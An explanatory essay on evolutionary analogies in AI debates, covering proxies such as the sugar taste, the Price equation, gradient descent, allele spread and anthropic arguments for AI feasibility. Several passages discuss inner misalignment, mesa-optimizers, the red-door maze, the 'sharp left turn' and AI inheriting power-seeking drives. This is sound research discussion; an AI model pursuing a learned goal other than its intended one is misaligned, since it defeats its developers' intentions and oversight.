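# Evolutionary analogies in arguments about AI, and whether human cognition is a ceiling

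## What is being compared when evolution is used to reason about AI?

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced general intelligence without a designer. People who study artificial intelligence therefore look to it for evidence on questions they cannot yet settle by observation: whether engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a person, what such a machine would pursue, and how far its abilities could exceed human ones. In an evolutionary analogy, they infer from something that happened in the history of life that something similar will, or could, happen in the development of AI. Much of the disagreement about these analogies arises because people who appeal to "evolution" have different comparisons in mind.

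### A taste for sugar

The human liking for sweet food is the clearest of the standard examples. *The Human Sweet Tooth* (Reed and McDaniel, 2006) explains it by what sweetness signals, which is that a food has calories and is unlikely to be poisonous. In nature, sweetness comes mostly from fruit and honey. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* points out that ripe fruit spoils and others may eat it first, so a strong appetite for it was an advantage where food was scarce. Then people learned to refine sugar from cane and beet, and later to make compounds that taste intensely sweet but supply almost no energy. *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* (Coccurello, 2025) describes these sweeteners as uncoupling sweetness from calories, yet people still like the taste. Sweet things can also be poisonous, as antifreeze is, and Reed and McDaniel attribute to it a large share of fatal accidental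 poisonings in dogs.

This case illustrates most of the terms needed for the wider argument. The liking for sweetness spread through natural selection, the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies become more common. Sweetness was a proxy, something an agent pursues that accompanied the selected outcome in the past. The supermarket then brought a distribution shift, a difference between the situations that shaped a system and those it later meets. Such a shift is not always harmful. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, contrasts a nervous system that recognises only the exact outline of a rattlesnake with one that recognises snakes in general. The second would cope with a new species of snake.

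### How natural selection works

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. Individuals in a population differ. Offspring tend to resemble their parents in the ways that individuals differ. And different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Where all this holds, and the cycle repeats, the variants that leave more copies usually spread. (Usually, because some populations meet the conditions and settle into a stable mixture.)

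Darwin illustrated natural selection with wolves, and invented numbers can show how it works. Half the wolves in a pack have legs 60 centimetres long and half have legs 70 centimetres long, so the mean is 65. The long-legged wolves catch more prey and raise 12 pups for every 8 that the others raise. If pups inherit their parents' leg length exactly, 60 per cent of the next generation have long legs and the mean is 66. The mean rose because the long-legged wolves raised more pups, without any individual wolf's legs growing longer.

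Biologists write this step with the Price equation, which splits the change in the average of any trait into two parts:

change in the mean = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is the value of the trait and w is relative fitness, the number of copies a type leaves divided by the population's average. The covariance measures how much the trait and relative fitness vary together, and for the wolves it is exactly one centimetre. The remaining term accounts for any change in the trait between parent and offspring, which is set to zero in this example.

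An organism can also spread its genes through its relatives. Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's effect on the number of copies of its genes in later generations, through both its own offspring and those of its relatives. A daughter shares half of her mother's genes by descent, and a niece shares on average a quarter of her aunt's, so two nieces who survive only because of their aunt's help add as much to the aunt's fitness as one daughter. Even this measure only approximates what selection favours, since some genes spread without helping the organism that carries them to reproduce.

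Evolution does not plan ahead. When a writer says that evolution "wanted" people to have children, this is shorthand for which genes left more copies in the past. In the online dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a participant who had long argued that humans are misaligned with evolution's aim concluded that evolution has no aim, because it does not plan when it shapes organisms. A weaker form of the argument survives, in which a process selected very hard for one thing and produced a creature that pursues another. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critique, raises the same objection about goals and accepts much the same weaker version.

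Evolution's lack of foresight also helps to explain why proxies are so common. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, use squirrels as an example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A squirrel can hide nuts without knowing about winter. Ancestors with a slight urge to hide food survived more winters, so the urge spread without any squirrel being able to plan for spring. They explain the taste for sugar similarly. Selection could easily find genes that connect a taste receptor to an existing reward system, but genes that connect reward to the concept of nutrition would have required an animal that already had the concept.

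### How training works

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large sets of calculations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a score to train the system on, called the training objective, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights to improve that score. When a lower score is better, researchers call it a loss.

Gradient descent is the usual algorithm. It starts from random weights, runs the network on some examples and measures the loss. It then computes a slope for every weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Finally it moves every weight a little way downhill, and repeats:

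new θ = old θ − η × slope

where θ now stands for a weight and η for the size of the step. Take a toy network with one weight and a loss of (θ − 3)². At θ = 1 the loss is 4 and the slope is −4. With η at 0.1 the weight moves to 1.4 and the loss drops to 2.56. A language model goes through the same motions with billions of weights at once, and for much of its training the loss is its error in predicting the next word. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) presents these steps as an inner loop. Around it runs an outer loop, which restarts training with different settings.

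Reinforcement learning suits tasks with no correct answer to copy. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm changes the weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Steven Byrnes describes a program that learns Pac-Man. An inner algorithm takes pixels as input and outputs moves. An outer algorithm, which probably uses gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it tends to play better.

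A trained agent can face a situation like the sweetener, where the goal it learned and the intended goal lead to different behaviour. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, where every door in training is red. Reaching the door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours the intended goal over the other. A maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would reveal which goal the agent had learned. This thought experiment shows only that training can leave the agent's goal undetermined, not how often agents learn the wrong one.

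Selection and gradient descent are also mathematically similar. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives both from the Price equation. Selection changes a population's average trait by the variation in that trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. Gradient descent moves a single set of weights down the slope of the loss, with the step size in place of the variation. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove that training a network by randomly mutating its weights, and accepting or rejecting each mutation by its effect on the loss, is equivalent to gradient descent plus random noise when the mutations are very small. In their simulations, the correspondence also held for mutations of finite size.

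Gradient descent and evolution also differ at this level. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) likens gradient descent to selection from a single initial stock of random weight patterns. Training amplifies the useful patterns but cannot add new variation to them, whereas mutation adds variation in every generation of wolves.

### Two places to put the genome

Whitelam and colleagues mutate weights, which suggests that weights correspond to genes. Hubinger and colleagues similarly compare natural selection to gradient descent, calling each a "base optimizer", and they call the human brain a "mesa-optimizer", their term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

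But a genome does not list the connections of a brain. It has around three billion base pairs, according to *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021), far fewer than the brain has connections. It directs the growth of a nervous system that does most of its learning after birth. Evolution also produced the brain's learning rules and whatever serves as its loss functions. On this view, a genome resembles the short program in which developers specify a network's architecture, learning algorithm and rewards, and the counterpart of gradient descent is within-lifetime learning.

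| | Natural selection | AI, if the genome matches the weights | AI, if the genome matches the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes in a population | The network's weights | Architecture, learning rule and reward function |
| What scores it | Inclusive genetic fitness | The training objective | Developers' tests of the finished system |
| What results | A body and a brain ready to learn | A trained network | An untrained network ready to learn |
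| What then learns | The brain, within a lifetime | The trained network, while in use, if it learns at all | The network, during training |

Midler and Vazquez (2026) simulated selection in this designing role in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They report that selection can give networks a starting structure that speeds up their later learning, though the journal assessed the evidence as incomplete.

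The human liking for sugar shows how the choice of match changes the lesson for AI. If genes match weights, the liking for sweetness is a goal that ended up inside a trained system, which is a reason to worry that gradient descent may install goals other than the training objective. If genes match the design, sweetness is closer to a term in the reward function, and an AI's goals should be compared with what a person comes to want through experience of that reward, such as a particular bakery. The worry is then that developers may write a reward without foreseeing the world in which it will operate. Researchers disagree about which match is right, and Byrnes states his position in his title.

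### Four inferences

Arguments from evolution reach four different conclusions, and they rest on different facts about it.

One conclusion people draw from evolution is that engineers can build minds. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce something comparable. Because the argument relies on this difference, selection doesn't have to closely resemble training.

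Another argument is about the goals AI systems will have. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, yet most people do not care how common their genes are, and some choose to have no children. Training may likewise produce a system that pursues a goal other than the objective it was trained on, which researchers call inner misalignment. The argument already appears in teaching material. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses the human case to explain that a learned objective need only agree with the training objective on the training data. This argument requires evolution and training to actually resemble each other, because it predicts the outcome of one from the outcome of the other.

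That inference predicts a mismatch but not what the system would pursue instead. *The Selfish Machine* makes a more specific argument about drives. It reasons that alien life almost certainly arose by natural selection and, because selection is so competitive, might well share human selfishness and hunger for power. Whether this applies to machines depends on whether anything in their development resembles competition between organisms to leave copies.

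The remaining conclusion is about how far machines could surpass humans. Brains face biological limits that digital systems escape, which suggests that intelligence greater than ours is possible. One objection, the evolutionary optimality challenge, is the question of why we haven't already evolved greater intelligence if it would be an improvement. Some writers also claim that human abilities suddenly went beyond what selection had built in, and that AI will make a similar jump, called a "sharp left turn". Quintin Pope rejects this analogy in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*.

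A person can consistently accept some of these arguments and reject others. But the argument that evolution shows machine minds are feasible relies on developers having foresight that selection lacked. Anyone who also uses evolution to argue that the machines' goals will go astray has to explain why that foresight would not help developers set the goals they intend.

### Three meanings of "ceiling"

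People who ask whether human cognition is a ceiling may have any of three limits in mind. The first is the limit of human brains, which is what a brain grown from a human genome can do, given its size, the speed of its cells and a power supply of about 20 watts. The second is the limit of any possible mind, including a machine of any size, and would come from physics, mathematics, or problems that more thought does not help with. The third is the limit of learning from human data, since a system that only imitates what people have written may never do much better than the best of them. This third limit does not apply to a program that learns a board game by playing against itself, because it uses no human examples.

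Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. The energy neurons use constrains brains but not data centres. If models trained to imitate human text stopped improving at the level of human experts, other training methods might still go further.

### When an analogy is evidence

Darwin argued partly by analogy, from what breeders do with pigeons and dogs to what nature might do. In a letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), he wrote that the comparison made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree". The rest of his case was the number of facts the hypothesis explained. Hubinger and colleagues are similarly modest, offering evolution as "an evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive close scrutiny.

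In an argument by analogy, we infer that because two things are alike in some known respects, a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The strength of the argument cannot be judged by counting the likenesses. For example, the relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour tend to flock together, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of equal length do too. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required that, in the familiar case, the likenesses be causally connected to the feature being inferred for the other case.

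The encyclopedia describes this as arguably too strict. Benjamin Franklin knew of a dozen properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and in 1749 he used them to predict that metal points would attract lightning, without knowing the cause. But Franklin had observed many similarities and could test his prediction by putting up a rod. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, and a single case cannot establish a pattern of similarities, so the shared feature has to be the one that caused the known outcome.

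Shared mathematics does not meet that standard. Frank calls his law a universal mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and the Price equation holds for anything with an average that changes. There are at least two possible causes in the sugar case. Our liking for sugar may have stopped tracking nutrition because selection acted on results, over a range of diets in which sweetness and calories nearly always coincided. Training can share that feature, as the red doors show. Another possible cause, which Yudkowsky and Soares stress, is that our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand food. In that case the parallel holds only if a network acquires its motives before its concepts, which we can find out only by studying networks.

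## Where could a designer improve on evolved minds?

Being able to plan does not by itself make people better designers than natural selection. By one account, medicine did more harm than good until about 1900, even though doctors could plan and repairing a body that once worked should be easier than improving a healthy one. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, treat that record as a reason for caution about enhancing human beings. They suggest asking the evolutionary optimality challenge of every proposal: if the change would be an enhancement, why have we not already evolved that way?

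Bostrom and Sandberg define an enhancement as a change that makes some part of a person work better than its normal healthy state, or that adds a new ability such as a magnetic sense. An enhancement need not be desirable, since few people would benefit from sweat glands that produce more sweat. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, had already proposed a blunter rule, that any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. Bostrom and Sandberg instead ask why humans have not already evolved a proposed enhancement, and sometimes there is a good answer.

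In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) give three kinds of good reason why evolution might not already have made an improvement. Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved (altered tradeoffs). Selection may have been unable to produce the improvement, even though it would have helped our ancestors (evolutionary incapacity). Or the change may be good by our standards without helping anyone pass on more copies of their genes (value discordance). None of these reasons requires human engineering to be better than natural selection. Someone who could never build a car can still fit winter tyres when the weather changes, or use the car for something it wasn't designed to do, such as collecting rainwater.

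### Altered tradeoffs

Most traits are compromises, and the best compromise depends on the surroundings. Humans spent at least the last 200,000 years mostly as hunter-gatherers, who needed to notice movement at the edge of their vision because it could be a predator or an enemy. An office worker has to look at a spreadsheet for hours. Drugs such as methylphenidate and amphetamine increase sustained focus but reduce people's looser awareness of their surroundings. Losing some of that awareness would have been dangerous for a hunter-gatherer but is usually a minor problem at a desk, which would explain why we did not evolve to concentrate better and why we might now benefit from doing so.

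Reading and formal mathematics are more extreme cases, because our ancestors did neither. Bostrom and colleagues think fairly small changes to the brain might greatly improve both, perhaps while making smell or navigation somewhat worse. Resources have changed as well as demands. Brains use a lot of energy, which matters less now that food is plentiful.

Sleep shows the limits of this kind of answer. If people slept only to save energy, staying awake with caffeine or modafinil would have little downside beyond the need for some extra food. But sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so nobody can say what a person gives up by sleeping less. That uncertainty is a reason to be cautious with such drugs but not to avoid them altogether, since long experience with a drug can also show that it is safe.

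JanBrauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, describes a common argument that ignores these complications. According to this argument, evolution has already optimised for cognitive performance because higher performance is better, so simple changes to brain chemistry are unlikely to help. He offers iodine supplements and coffee as counterexamples. Coffee is the better one, because iodine makes up for a shortage in the diet, which is closer to repair than to enhancement.

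Some enhancements don't require changing the brain. People tend to judge how common a danger is by how easily they can remember an example. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, an online essay, points out that this habit worked well when a story about a lion came from a neighbouring band, since there probably was a lion nearby. A news story about a shark attack may come from hundreds of miles away, and an editor chose it because such attacks are rare. People can now correct the resulting error by looking up statistics, which hunter-gatherers didn't have.

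### What selection could not reach

Some useful things are impossible for any organism to make. Bacteria can make microscopic crystals of metal, but no known biological process joins them into solid metal, so our lack of titanium skeletons does not suggest that they would be bad for us. The same applies to silicon chips that help a brain compute. Bostrom and colleagues add that this reasoning holds only if evolution had no way to get the same benefit, even with different materials. If a few more brain cells could have improved memory as much as a chip does, we still have to explain why we did not evolve them.

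In other cases the materials were available, but the intermediate steps were harmful. A local optimum is a state that any small change makes worse, even though some larger change would make it better. The human appendix may be an example. It easily becomes infected, and the infection was often fatal before surgery existed, so our ancestors might have been better off without the organ. But people with a smaller appendix seem to get appendicitis more often, so selection would have had to remove it in one step, as a surgeon can.

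The sickle-cell allele is a clearer example, because we can calculate where selection gets stuck. (Alleles are alternative versions of a gene, and a person inherits two copies of most genes.) People with two sickle-cell alleles have a severe anaemia, while people with one have some protection against malaria. Suppose that in a malarial region people with no sickle-cell allele leave 10 per cent fewer surviving children than people with one, and people with two leave 90 per cent fewer. These numbers are invented. Let q be the share of all copies of the gene that are sickle-cell alleles. An ordinary copy is paired with another ordinary copy with probability 1 − q, so on average it loses 0.1(1 − q). A sickle-cell copy is paired with another with probability q and loses 0.9q. The frequencies stop changing when the two losses are equal:

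0.1(1 − q) = 0.9q, so q = 0.1

When the sickle-cell allele makes up 10 per cent of a population's copies of the gene, 1 per cent of babies have two sickle-cell alleles, 18 per cent have one and 81 per cent have none. Everyone would do best with exactly one, but selection cannot keep a population in that state, because when both parents have one, on average a quarter of their children inherit two and another quarter inherit none. A clinic that screens embryos could choose those with exactly one. Bostrom and colleagues also mention a variant called HbC, which protects people with two copies against malaria without causing sickle-cell anaemia. It stays rare because, on their account, a single copy paired with either of the more common alleles is a disadvantage, and a new allele nearly always starts out as a single copy. A genetic engineer could supply both copies at once.

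Selection can also keep an allele that harms the mind if the allele helps in some other way. The ε4 allele of the apolipoprotein E gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and lowers the rate of childhood diarrhoea. A designer might keep the allele active in children and silence it in adults. Other genes that limit such damage often evolve, but only over long periods.

### How fast a useful allele spreads

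Even an improvement with no harmful intermediate steps may not have had time to spread. Let p be the frequency of a new allele, and suppose each copy raises its carrier's fitness by a proportion s. In each generation p then rises by about

s × p × (1 − p)

which is the covariance term of the Price equation applied to a trait that a gene copy either has or lacks. The odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of about 1 + s per generation, so after t generations

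ln(final odds) = ln(starting odds) + st

An allele with an advantage of 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations to rise from 0.01 per cent of a population to 50 per cent. At 25 years per generation, that is about 230,000 years. The allele's odds grow by a factor of 9,999, from 1:9,999 to 1:1, so st = ln(9,999), or about 9.21, where s is the advantage (0.001) and t is the number of generations.

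Bostrom and colleagues give the same figure, but for a recessive allele, one that has an effect only in people with two copies. That is a slip, and the right answer for a recessive allele is about a thousand times larger. A copy now helps only if the person's other copy is the same, which happens with probability p. Its average advantage is therefore sp instead of s, and the rise per generation becomes

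s × p² × (1 − p)

Summing the generations from a starting frequency p₀ to a final frequency p gives

t = (1/s) × [1/p₀ − 1/p + ln(final odds / starting odds)]

For the same start and finish, the terms in the bracket are 10,000, minus 2, plus 9.21. Multiplying by 1,000 gives about ten million generations, or 250 million years, roughly as long as mammals have existed. Almost all of that time passes while the allele is rare. At a frequency of 0.01 per cent, one person in 100 million has two copies, so selection rarely acts on the allele.

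Both results assume a very large population that mates at random. In a population of 10,000 people, a frequency of 0.01 per cent means two copies among 20,000, and chance would probably eliminate them or make them common long before selection could. Small populations can therefore speed up the spread of an allele, but they also lose most of the useful ones. The corrected figure makes lag a better explanation than the chapter suggests, at least for improvements that need two copies of a rare allele.

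Selection can be much faster when the advantage is large. Most people lose the ability to digest milk sugar after infancy. Alleles that preserve this ability spread over the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, as people began to drink milk beyond childhood. The first formula gives an advantage of about 2.3 per cent per copy for an allele that rises from 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent in 10,000 years, or about 400 generations. Still, only about 35 per cent of adults worldwide can digest milk sugar. The rest can take lactase pills, which they need because selection has lagged behind the change in diet.

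### Good for fitness, for a person or for society

Contraceptives are a simpler case. People value control over when they have children, but an ancestor who could switch off her fertility at will would probably have left fewer descendants, which would explain why we did not evolve that ability. This mismatch may not last; Bostrom and colleagues note that selection could eventually produce people who dislike contraceptives or want as many children as possible.

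Value discordance arises partly because people do not pursue fitness for its own sake, and partly because what is best for a person can differ from what is best for society. In ageing, fitness and the person's own good diverge. *Evolution, Genetic Engineering, and Human Enhancement* (Powell, Kahane and Savulescu, 2012) explains ageing with an argument from the biologist George Williams. Animals die of accidents and predators even if they do not age, so fewer of them are alive at each later age. A gene that helps the young and harms the old can therefore spread. If only one adult in ten reaches 60, a gene that leaves those survivors with fewer children, by 10 per cent of a person's usual number, lowers the average by only 1 per cent. A 2 per cent gain at age 20 more than makes up for that loss. People who reach 60 still have good reason to want the harm removed.

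Moods work similarly. People quickly get used to improvements in their lives and go back to feeling that things are barely adequate. That presumably kept our ancestors from becoming complacent, but it leaves many of us less happy than we would like to be. Anxiety is even simpler to explain. If running from a rustle in the grass uses one unit of an animal's energy, and staying when the rustle is a lion does harm equivalent to losing 100 units, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above one in 100. An animal with well-calibrated anxiety could therefore have up to 99 needless frights for every useful one. People who live where there are no lions might reasonably want to be frightened less often.

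Pain is a harder case. It stops people from walking on a broken ankle, and people born unable to feel it injure themselves badly. Abolishing it would be bad for the person as well as for fitness. Dulling it after a doctor has set the bone is different, because the warning is no longer needed. The answer to the challenge can therefore depend on the circumstances, even for the same feeling.

Anyone who uses value discordance to argue that better long-term memory would be good for us, although selection did not favour it, should expect better memory to have lowered fitness somehow, and should try to find out how. Geneticists bred a strain of mice, nicknamed "Doogie", with enhanced memory, and the mice were also more sensitive to pain. If nobody can identify the drawback in advance, it may be serious. If someone can, and we would gladly accept it, the challenge no longer counts against the proposal,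 although the drug or gene may still fail for ordinary reasons.

Compassion shows how society's interests can differ from the individual's. A more compassionate hunter-gatherer would have been less able to threaten revenge, and might have spared an enemy who later returned. Her compassion would have helped the people around her but put her at a disadvantage. A drug that increased compassion could therefore be good for society but bad for the person who took it. By contrast, *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* suggests that we evolved an inflated view of ourselves because it helps us persuade others. This view may be pleasant and useful for the person who holds it, but not for the people it misleads.

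An evolutionarily stable strategy is a pattern of behaviour that persists because no individual gains by departing from it. Peahens prefer peacocks with extravagant tails, so a male with a modest tail finds no mate, even though peafowl as a species would probably do better if every male had a smaller one. Selection among individuals does not bring about improvements that require everyone to change together, but people can sometimes agree to make them. The designer of a new mind faces a similar choice, since a mind that serves its user well may leave everyone else worse off.

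### Is selection too poor an engineer for the challenge to matter?

Some bioethicists think the challenge overstates how well selection works. Powell and Buchanan (2011), in *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, attack the influential idea that nature is a master engineer. The US President's Council on Bioethics, for example, warned in 2003 against ill-considered attempts to improve a body and mind that it called "delicately balanced". Powell and Buchanan reply that selection works under severe constraints and destroys life on a vast scale. Locke (2020), in *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing*, counts a dozen defects of evolution on their list, including that it favours survival and leaves many features badly designed. An abstract by the biologist Douglas Futuyma, reproduced in the Evolution and Medicine Review, supports their view, describing a growing recognition that species often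 fail to adapt despite having plenty of genetic variation. If selection misses improvements that often, the absence of a trait is weak evidence that the trait would harm us.

*Breaking evolution's chains* (2011), the journal version of the argument, criticizes rules of caution based on evolutionary history for two reasons. The rules assume that selection has made most traits close to optimal, and a trait's history can mislead us about what will happen if we change it. The article recommends studying how genes and traits affect one another as an organism develops.

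Bostrom and colleagues answer the first complaint well. Their method is to look for places where selection fell short. Someone who overrates selection will raise too many false alarms about proposed improvements, so a proposal that passes even then deserves more confidence. But false alarms also lead people to abandon improvements that would have worked. The reply also doesn't address the second complaint, because a proposal can pass when somebody has got the evolutionary history wrong. Surgical records are better evidence of what happens when a patient loses an appendix than any account of why humans have one. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a full understanding of the mechanisms would make their method unnecessary. Powell and Buchanan concede that there is a kernel of truth in the wisdom of nature and that genetic engineers need some rules of caution. The two sides still disagree about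 how much weight evolutionary history deserves when nobody yet understands the mechanism, which is the usual situation with brains.

Evolutionary stories about why a trait exists are often hard to check. *More Thumbs Than Rules* describes the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's complaint that biologists divide an organism into separate traits and invent a purpose for each. Such biologists would assume, for example, that distractibility once protected people from predators, when it might equally be a side effect of something else or ordinary variation that selection never removed.

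*Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* describes two ways to test such claims. If a trait evolved separately in several lineages, biologists can check whether it appears under the conditions that supposedly favoured it. Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, evolved eyes independently and both have a lens and an iris, which suggests that those parts are adaptations. The inverted retina of vertebrates probably isn't an adaptation. Biologists can also work out from physics and physiology how a trait should vary if it solves a given problem, and then check whether it varies that way. Both methods suit pain, sleep and vigilance, which many animals share. They are much less useful for human-level abstract reasoning, which has evolved only once. Where several evolutionary explanations remain plausible, Bostrom and colleagues recommend working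 through each one. If every explanation favours the change, uncertainty about which is true matters less.

### Designing a mind from nothing

So far the designer has been altering a human being. Someone who builds a mind from scratch has no working system to damage, which removes much of the reason for caution. The lack of an ability in humans is also weaker evidence about whether a machine should have it. For example, people may lack perfect recall because storing memories uses energy, which would hardly matter to a machine that stores data on disk. But if people forget because discarding detail helps them see general patterns, a machine that learns might have the same reason to forget. The challenge is still worth posing, but any answer has to consider the task a mind performs as well as the body it runs in.

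Altered tradeoffs and value discordance explain how an engineer of modest skill could adapt an excellent existing system to new conditions or a new purpose. They give no reason to think that the same engineer could build such a system from scratch. Only evolutionary incapacity helps to support that claim, because it concerns materials and methods that selection never had.

Evolution also gives some assurance that a mind's parts work together. As *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains, biologists who find a complex adaptation infer that it arose through many small improvements. Each improvement had to work alongside the animal's existing parts. This is one reason altering a single part can do harm. Powell and colleagues report the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that the mental systems behind our biases also bring substantial benefits, so changing them would probably impair some functions.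 The New Atlantis' *Human Nature is Here to Stay* goes further, predicting that enhancing desirable traits without side effects will be very difficult, if not impossible.

A designer who leaves out a feature of evolved minds has to find another way to perform its function. An artificial agent without pain still needs some way to notice damage and give it priority over whatever else it is doing. One that is permanently content needs another reason to keep trying. But evolution provides evidence only of how well these features served reproduction in past environments, and jealousy and vengefulness may fit very well into a mind that we would not choose to copy.

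The contrast between planning and blind search can also be overstated, since engineers search too. *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology* gives the example of Antoni Gaudí, who found shapes for his buildings by hanging weights from ropes. Architects using computers later arrived at nearly identical shapes. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* suggests that inventions as varied as violins and scientific theories may have come from similar trial and error.

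Training a neural network combines design with search. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so the network's parts become suited to one another in the situations that training covered. If a developer later attaches a separate memory or a new source of reward, they cannot assume it suits the rest of the network until somebody trains or tests the combination as a whole.

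## Does human evolution show that machine intelligence can be built?

Natural selection produced human intelligence by search alone, and in 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that people should therefore be able to produce it too, and fairly soon. He compared the problem with flight, because birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane.

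The philosopher David Chalmers later gave a stricter version, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, by mechanical and non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

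In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "before long" to mean within centuries and counts a system as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average person.

Almost everyone who accepts modern biology accepts the premise that evolution produced human intelligence. Denying it means claiming that something other than physical mechanism helped produce the mind. A weaker objection is that brains use physical processes no computer can reproduce. Chalmers points out that an artificial mind need not be an ordinary computer, so engineers could build a device that uses those processes.

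The other premise is much harder to defend. People cannot yet make everything evolution has made. For example, no machine can heal itself and reproduce as a mouse does. Anyone who uses the argument has to explain why intelligence should be different, and Shulman and Bostrom discuss two ways to do this.

### Solving the problem or replaying the search

One way is to argue from how hard the problem is. If trial and error was enough to find a design for intelligence, such designs cannot be extremely rare, and engineers who can plan should find one too. Shulman and Bostrom call this the argument from problem difficulty, and it runs as follows:

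1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it was not very hard for evolution.
3. If it was not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

In the slides for his talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman describes evolution as giving an upper bound on the difficulty of creating intelligence. He notes that fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were all harder for evolution than for a modern civilisation. But evolution also had far more time and far larger populations than any laboratory. Evidence of how much engineers' planning makes up for this has to come from engineering. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone optimistic enough about engineers would not need the evolutionary argument, since they would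 expect engineers to solve even problems that defeat blind search.

The other way is to copy evolution's search process. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that if computers become fast enough to run as much selection as our ancestors went through, developers could use such a program to produce intelligence without understanding how intelligence works. This argument relies on a claim about computing power instead of the claim about engineers.

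Both arguments assume that human intelligence was not very hard to evolve. This does not follow from the fact that it evolved.

### Why our own existence is poor evidence

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not tell us how likely it is to evolve on a planet with life. Shulman and Bostrom describe two kinds of universe. In one, intelligence evolves on most planets that have life (Non-hard Intelligence). In the other, it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one living planet in 10^1000 (Hard Intelligence). If the universe is big enough, a civilisation will arise somewhere in either case, and its biologists will discover that evolution on their planet produced intelligent beings, as ours have. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

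*Observer selection effects*, a text from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists things that may have had to go right for us to exist: a moon that steadies the Earth, a giant neighbouring planet that deflects comets, and a long run of improbable evolutionary steps. It notes that every intelligent species would have coincidences like these in its past.

Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, but people would exist to study evolution even if no animal had it. Suppose we thought it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1 per cent of planets with civilisations or on all of them. Finding sonar on our planet should then make us think it 100 times as likely that sonar evolves on all of them as on 1 per cent. Finding intelligence here gives us no such evidence, because we could not have found our planet without it.

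Philosophers disagree about how to turn this intuition into a rule. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading proposals with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Suppose you are one of these people and understand the set-up, and the number on your door turns out to be 10 or lower. What probability should you give to heads?

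Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which is the group you count yourself as belonging to. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, only 1 per cent of people are. So

P(heads) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101

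or about 99 per cent.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number you should think tails 100 times as likely. The low number then favours heads by a factor of 100. The two factors cancel, so you end up thinking heads and tails equally likely.

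Shulman gives an example that makes the Self-Indication Assumption look reasonable. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should strongly suspect tails. The assumption treats existing like getting a call. Someone who rejects it can reply that people who aren't called can still observe that they weren't, whereas people who never exist can't observe anything.

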